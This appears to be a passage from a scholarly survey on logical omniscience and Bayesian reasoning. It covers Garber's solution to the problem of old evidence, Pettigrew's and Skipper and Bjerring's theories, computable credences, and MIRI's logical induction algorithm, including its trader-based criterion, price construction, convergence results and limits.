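Some logical idealization remains, because the agent must still be certain of every tautology that can be built from the sentences entered using "and", "or" and "not". Garber calls this "a far cry from logical omniscience", which is true when there are only three sentences. Eells replied that even a limited language contains tautologies too complex for anyone to recognise. A truth table for 300 unanalysed sentences would have about 10⁹⁰ rows.

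### Whether credence has to rise

Garber's central theorem is that for any starting credences in h and in "h entails e" strictly between 0 and 1, some coherent ways of filling in the table make the discovery raise credence in h. Other ways leave that credence unchanged or lower it. With the same totals, a top left entry of 0.16 would leave credence in h at 0.4, and an entry of 0.1 would lower it to 0.25.

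The discovery raises credence in h exactly when the scientist thinks "h entails e" is more likely if h is true than if h is false. In the example, these probabilities are 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Garber could not find an illuminating general account of when a scientist ought to think this. It would be odd, for instance, to think it about Kepler's laws and an arbitrary hypothesis in biology. So the theorem shows that Einstein's change of mind could have been rational, but not that his credence had to rise. Garber also left it to historians to check whether Einstein really was unsure of the entailment at first, though Glymour told him that the facts fit.

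Glymour agreed that discovering a logical connection is what matters, but he thought this made credences the least interesting part of the account. In his view, a theory of evidence should describe the connection itself. Garber replied that connections of the kind Glymour described are too easy to find. With a suitably contrived extra assumption, data from sociology can count as an instance of an equation in physics. Garber argued that credences can explain why some connections should impress us and others should not. That is a fair reply, but it makes the explanation depend even more on the starting credences, and Garber says little about them in his theory.

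Several later papers try to supply what is missing. Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, which appeared in the same volume as Garber's paper, adds to Garber's treatment and renames the problem "new explanation of common knowledge". Hartmann and Fitelson's *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) and Sprenger's *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2015) look for more general conditions under which credence rises. They also allow h to explain e without entailing it, for example by making e probable.

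These solutions are still disputed. Kinney's *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2019) accepts Garber's original argument for the sake of discussion but argues that the two 2015 versions are either unsound or poorly motivated. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* argues that no approach of this type can solve the problem. Eva and Hartmann's *On the Origins of Old Evidence* (2019) reports that no solution has won general acceptance, and proposes that old evidence supports a theory when we become more confident that the theory is the only way to account for it.

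### Pettigrew's version of Hacking's theory

Pettigrew returns to personal possibility and answers both of Garber's complaints about it. To avoid relying on knowledge, he counts a world as personally possible for someone until they have ruled it out by some mental activity, such as observing, reasoning or listening to a teacher. Logically impossible worlds can therefore be personally possible.

The mathematical structure comes from a theorem of de Finetti's. Each sentence has the value 1 in worlds where it is true and 0 in worlds where it is false. A person is safe from Dutch books across a set of worlds exactly when their credences are a weighted average of the sentences' values in those worlds. Pettigrew applies the theorem to the personally possible worlds and shows that the accuracy argument leads to the same rule.

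How much the rule constrains a person's credences depends on what the person has worked out. Suppose someone has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B".

| What the person has noticed | Worlds left | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are connected | 8 | Any credences from 0 to 1 will do |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A) and at least P(B), but no more than P(A) + P(B) |
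| A and B cannot both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

The ordinary additivity axiom appears only at the last stage, once the person has done the reasoning that justifies it.

Pettigrew also explains how to change credences between stages. Suppose that at the second stage the person's credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". The only weights that give these averages are 2/12 for the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If the person then discovers that A and B are not both true, the first world drops out and the other weights rise proportionally, to 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10. The new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". Ordinary conditionalization could not produce this change, because the person had not assigned a credence to "A and B". Pettigrew calls the more general rule superconditioning.

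Garber's method is still needed for the problem of old evidence. If someone has credences only in h and e, discovering that h entails e can rule out only the world where h is true and e is false. Someone who is certain of e already gives that world zero probability, so the discovery doesn't change their credences. For it to change their credence in h, they must also have had a credence in "h entails e".

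Pettigrew explains what is wrong with not bothering to reason by generalising Hacking's example with a theorem that Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, a person should expect that information that takes no resources to get will never make a later decision worse on average, and will make it better if it might change what they choose. When getting information does take time or other resources, the person should get it if the expected improvement outweighs the resources used. A logic teacher who doubts a simple law is therefore irrational, because the teacher could check it in a moment, but a new student who doubts it may not be, because the student may have better things to do than check. An ideal agent whose reasoning uses no resources should know all of logic, but it need not know all the empirical facts, because observation still uses resources. Pettigrew thus draws the same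 contrast between logic and observation that Smithies defended on different grounds.

The weak point is that the person estimates the improvement from their own credences, which may be badly wrong. In the contest with the binary numbers, someone who starts out certain, for no good reason, that the first product is larger will value guessing and calculating equally, at $2, so they will not think calculating is worth even a cent.

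### Competence without omniscience

Skipper and Bjerring argue that Garber replaces one unrealistic demand with another, because his agents must recognise every tautology in their limited language. Hacking makes no such demand, but they object that nothing in his theory represents ordinary people's ability to reason. They also think that people fall short of omniscience because they have limited resources for reasoning, not because they use a small language, as Garber's account implies.

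Their own proposal extends their step-counting logic from beliefs to credences by assigning probabilities to both possible and impossible worlds. If B follows from A in n steps, someone with credence x in A can reach a credence of at least x in B by some n steps of reasoning. For example, a person who is 70% confident of rain might not yet be 70% confident of "rain or snow", but can become so in one step.

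One drawback is that the usual formula for conditional credence, P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), no longer makes sense, because an impossible world can contain A and contain B without containing "A and B". Skipper and Bjerring instead take the total probability of the worlds that contain B and define conditional credence as the share that belongs to worlds that also contain A. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

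Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what people can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring answer that a general duty to draw every inference within reach would only fill people's heads with trivia. Pettigrew suggests combining the two theories, using step-counting to describe how people reach a logical fact and his own rules to determine when they should look for it and how they should update on it. The combined theory would still lack a good way to estimate in advance how long a search will take.

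### Computable credences

Recent work on computable Bayesian epistemology starts from a different limit, which is that a computer program must be able to compute an agent's credences. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, argue that this gives a more realistic model of Bayesian reasoners, and use it to study when an agent's credences converge to the truth as data come in. For such agents, the data sequences that guarantee convergence are exactly the algorithmically random ones, meaning those that are typical, by the agent's own probabilities, in a sense that algorithms can specify.

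Lopez-Wild shows that computability can also settle an old dispute about countable additivity, the axiom that extends additivity from two incompatible possibilities to an infinite list of them. De Finetti rejected the axiom because it rules out a fair lottery over all the natural numbers. In such a lottery, each number has probability 0, but the set of all numbers has probability 1. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute credences like these.

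To see why, suppose a program reads a description of a set piece by piece and must eventually give a first estimate of the set's probability, correct to within one-half. When it gives the estimate, it has read only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. The right answer is 1 if the set contains every number and 0 if it stops at m, so any estimate could be wrong. Lopez-Wild concludes that any agent with coherent and computable credences must obey countable additivity. *Testing for Priors* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) adds a method for choosing starting credences that a program could in principle carry out.

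These models keep most of the idealizations that Hacking and Garber wanted to remove. Lopez-Wild ignores limits on time and memory so that the results will apply to every possible computer, and keeps the requirement of coherence. Even with unlimited time and memory, conditionalization is not always computable. And since a program with unlimited time can calculate digit 10¹⁰⁰ of π, the model cannot represent someone who knows how to calculate the digit but has not yet done so.

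## MIRI's logical uncertainty programme and logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, came to the problem of logical omniscience through the design of AI systems. In 2015 two of its researchers, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, wrote *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty*. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, they wanted a theory of a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program but not the program's output. They thought that building "highly reliable artificial reasoners" would require such a theory, and that no satisfactory one existed. Their *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists logical uncertainty, along with decision theory, among the problems of designing reliable agents.

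In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue that practical AI systems will use shortcuts, and that engineers can trust a shortcut more if they can relate it to an ideal method known to behave well. Probability theory provides that ideal for learning from observations, but not for predicting the behaviour of other programs, because a coherent agent is already certain of what those programs will do.

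MIRI's researchers criticized several earlier proposals. Hacking, and later Paul Christiano in a 2014 MIRI report, allowed an agent to be less confident of B than of A until it has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and his co-authors object that this does not say what the credences should be before the proof. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined an attractive set of coherent credences in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed in the same year that no program can even approximate them. Demski's own 2012 method approaches coherent credences, but as MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* points out, coherence in the limit guarantees little about the approximations at any finite time.

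In 2015 Scott Garrabrant had one algorithm that approached coherence in the limit and another that gave sensible odds on sentences whose truth looks random to anyone without time to work it out. He set out to do both with one algorithm. He writes in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that in February 2016 he noticed it would be enough to require that no gambler who starts with finite wealth and sees the reasoner's odds each day can win without bound.

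### The criterion

The definition has four parts.

1. A deductive process publishes a growing list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day the reasoner sets a price from $0 to $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as the reasoner's credence.
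3. A trader produces instructions each day for buying and selling shares at the reasoner's prices. The instructions can depend on every price so far, including that day's. The trader must produce them in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
4. A trader exploits the prices if there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain.

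The amounts a trader "could" have gained or lost by a given day are based on the value of its cash and shares in every world that makes the sentences published so far by the deductive process true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many of these worlds are impossible. For example, a world where "every number is even" is true and "3 is even" is false can be included until the process publishes a sentence that rules it out. A person's reasoning eliminates Pettigrew's personally possible worlds in much the same way.

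A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose that a share in a sentence and a share in its negation each cost 40 cents. Exactly one of the two is worth $1, so a trader who buys both for 80 cents is certain to gain 20 cents, even without knowing what the sentence is about. If this happens only once, the trader gains just 20 cents, which does not count as exploiting the prices. If the prices stay at 40 cents, the trader can buy both shares every day, and its gains have no limit.

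Suppose that on each day n, "the nth digit of π is a 7" sells for 4 cents, and that a tenth of these sentences are true. A trader who buys one share in each gains 10 − 4 = 6 cents a share on average. The trader also has to limit its possible losses, since it pays at once but may have to wait a long time for the process to publish the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have the trader hold no more than one share's worth of unsettled bets at a time.

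A trader can profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, spending $5. If the process then publishes "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even if no one ever proves A or B separately.

Eells argued against Hacking's Dutch book standard that a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor may overlook the same inconsistencies. Logical induction largely avoids this problem because the traders include every polynomial-time strategy. If an inconsistency recurs indefinitely and an efficient method can find it, some trader will profit from it. But an inconsistency that occurs only a few times can still go unexploited, however obvious it is.

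### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing a program that produces the prices. On day n it does the following:

1. It lists the traders. To do this, it goes through every pairing of a computer program with a polynomial time limit, and runs each program for the time allowed. If the result is not a valid set of trading instructions, it counts as a decision not to trade. Every trader appears somewhere on this list, and the first n are active on day n.
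2. It caps their losses. Each trader gets a version with a budget of $1, another with a budget of $2, and so on. The program shrinks each version's trades so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any remaining world.
3. It combines their trades. The version of trader k with budget b has a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the whole combination can never lose more than $2.
4. It finds prices at which the combination can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences are true.

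The gains allowed by the last step add up to less than $1 over all days, so the combination does not exploit the prices. If any single trader exploited them, the combination would too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited and the other traders could reduce it by at most $2. So no trader exploits the prices.

To show that suitable prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues consider a rule for adjusting a set of prices. The rule raises the price of a sentence if the combination would buy it and lowers the price if the combination would sell it, but always keeps it between $0 and $1. If the adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combination buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost $0, so it cannot make a profit. The program tries different lists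 of fractions as prices until it finds one that is close enough.

This argument requires each trader's purchases to vary continuously with the prices. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, the sentence is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader who bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would therefore profit at every price. A continuous trader must buy less and less as the price approaches the point where it starts selling, so at some price it does not trade. In effect, it can respond to the price only with limited precision. According to Garrabrant's history, Jessica Taylor, a co-author of the paper, first suggested using continuity.

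### Coherence in the limit

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose the process has published a theorem but the theorem's price stays near 90 cents. A trader can buy a share every day and gain about 10 cents each time, so the price must approach $1. Similar trades enforce additivity. If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, but a share of "A or B" keeps costing less than a share of A plus a share of B, a trader can buy the first and sell the other two.

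If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price instead fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total but collect an unlimited number of shares, and in some remaining world every share is worth $1.

No program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic, so no program can compute these limiting prices. A program can compute only the daily prices that approach them, which makes the limiting prices limit computable. No stronger result is possible, but convergence is easy to achieve for theorems alone. A program could give every sentence credence 0 and switch to 1 when it finds a proof. Its credence in each theorem would eventually be correct, but it would never consider a theorem likely before finding a proof.

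### Patterns and frequencies

Logical inductors can assign high probabilities to theorems before they are proved. Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, though the axioms do not prove this in general, and that running it on input n takes far more than n days. For each n, the sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and is a theorem, because running the program would prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, long before the deductive process publishes that sentence. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many of these days, a trader could repeatedly buy a share and wait for the proof before buying another, gaining at least 10 cents each time.

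"Logical Induction" compares this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced theorems without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he could prove it.

The prices also come to fit the logical relations between sentences. In the example, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1, even if nobody can tell which is true. This addresses the complaint about Hacking and Christiano, since the prices begin to fit the relation before anyone has proved it for that input. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes a related result about programs that never halt. If there is no proof that such a program runs forever, the price of "it halts eventually" stays above $0, but the price of "it halts soon" approaches $0.

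Other sequences have no pattern that a trader can use, and for these the prices should match the frequency of true sentences. Sufficiently remote digits of π are an example. A program can calculate the nth digit in polynomial time, so a trader could buy shares only in the true sentences, and the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" would approach $0 or $1 instead of 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the Ack(n, n)th digit, where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. At n = 4, the digit's position is already far beyond 10¹⁰⁰.

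"Logical Induction" calls a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that an efficient method can make, even if the method uses the market prices. For such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. For example, if the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function are as hard to predict as they seem, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. Once the deductive process publishes a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves towards $0 or $1.

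Most people would give this answer about digit 10¹⁰⁰, and it now follows from a general criterion. But the theorem applies to the sequence in the long run and does not determine the price of a sentence about one particular digit on a given day.

Good credences can also look bad for a long time. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where each block has its own remote digit and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. Someone who cannot predict the digits should give each sentence a credence of one-half. But each block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so at the end of a block, most of the sentences so far will be true or most will be false. The proportion of true sentences never settles, so the theorem does not apply, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version that does. It covers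 only selections of sentences spaced widely enough that the earlier answers are known before the next sentence is reached.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Some sentences are about the prices themselves, such as "the price of A on day n is above 70 cents". For any efficiently computable sequence of such sentences, their prices on day n become accurate as n grows. In this example, the sentence's price approaches $1 when A's price is clearly above 70 cents and $0 when it is clearly below, with a margin of error around 70 cents that shrinks over time.

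This remains true for sentences that refer to their own prices, which seem designed to cause trouble. Let the nth sentence be "my price on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were noticeably below 80 cents, traders would buy, because the sentence would be true. If it were noticeably above, they would sell. As n grows, the price on day n gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on. Judged by any efficient test, the price is 80% likely to be below 80 cents.

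A logical inductor's price for a sentence today also approaches its expectation today of the sentence's price on a chosen later day. The inductor therefore does not keep giving a sentence a low price while its expected price for tomorrow is higher.

These results matter for an embedded reasoner, one that is part of the world it reasons about. An AI system is a program, so what it will conclude tomorrow may be a logical consequence of facts it already knows. To make plans, it may have to predict its own later credences, or the behaviour of other programs that are trying to predict it, so sentences that depend on its own credences can come up in ordinary planning. The standard Bayesian model does not allow uncertainty about such facts, and assigning only "true" or "false" leads to paradoxes. A logical inductor can give these sentences stable intermediate credences, which solves part of the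 problem of self-prediction but not the problem of choosing actions.

### Limits

The most serious limit is that the guarantees have no useful deadline. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days gives traders only a finite profit. Convergence could also take a very long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for a logical inductor over a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no program can calculate how long to wait before the price of a theorem is reliably close to $1.

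The proof assumes that such a program exists. Given any sentence and any margin, the program outputs a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether a given sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof, and the second looks for a price that is more than some margin below $1 after the day output for that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its limiting price is below $1, so the second succeeds. But no program can decide in general which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so the assumed program cannot exist.

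Mercier and colleagues similarly worried that limit computable credences can remain wrong for any length of time. Logical induction does better because its prices come to follow patterns among statements before the statements are proved. But the results showing this also concern only the long run, so they do not remove the worry.

The algorithm is also extremely inefficient, since it simulates more and more traders and finds prices by trial and error. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not meant for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no program can carry out but which combines many predictors and gives more weight to the accurate ones, as is common in practical statistics. They suggest testing whether a small market of simple traders could work well in a limited domain.

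The algorithm also does not select which questions to spend computation on, and a person who needs to know one digit of π cannot direct it to that digit. Savage's complaint that the theory should account for the effort of thinking therefore still applies, and the algorithm has no counterpart to Hacking's calculation of when thinking is worthwhile.

A logical inductor also does not always become certain of a generalization that is true in every case, though one might want it to. In the example of the program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2, the inductor comes to expect each new output to be one of these numbers, but its credence that every output is 0, 1 or 2 stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms do not prove it. Under Hutter and colleagues' method, a reasoner does become certain of true generalizations, but no program can approximate its credences. Garrabrant and colleagues chose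 a method that a program can carry out, and no such method can both guarantee this certainty and be coherent in the limit.

"Logical Induction" offers a modest answer to the problem of old evidence. A logical inductor can find new patterns in data it already has, so old observations can come to support a new way of predicting. But it finds these patterns by trying every efficient method in turn, which explains little about how Einstein arrived at general relativity.

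### Variations and later presentations

The same construction works with other sets of traders. Restricting them to linear-time strategies would produce a less capable reasoner. The sentences could also describe empirical facts, such as the pixels of a webcam image, so that a single market would handle both empirical and logical uncertainty.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account of the theory. It states the same criterion, which it describes roughly as requiring that no polynomial-time trader with "finite risk tolerance" can make unlimited profits.

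Levine's (2026) survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety*, presents logical induction as a tool for programs that can read each other's code. It describes FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. A version with limited time can only find a proof or fail to find one, but an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available. Levine suggests that the agent could get this from a logical inductor's price for "the opponent cooperates".

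The agent could act on the price as a credence, but the criterion does not guarantee that this credence would be good in any single game. The results about patterns would apply only if the game belonged to a long sequence of similar games.
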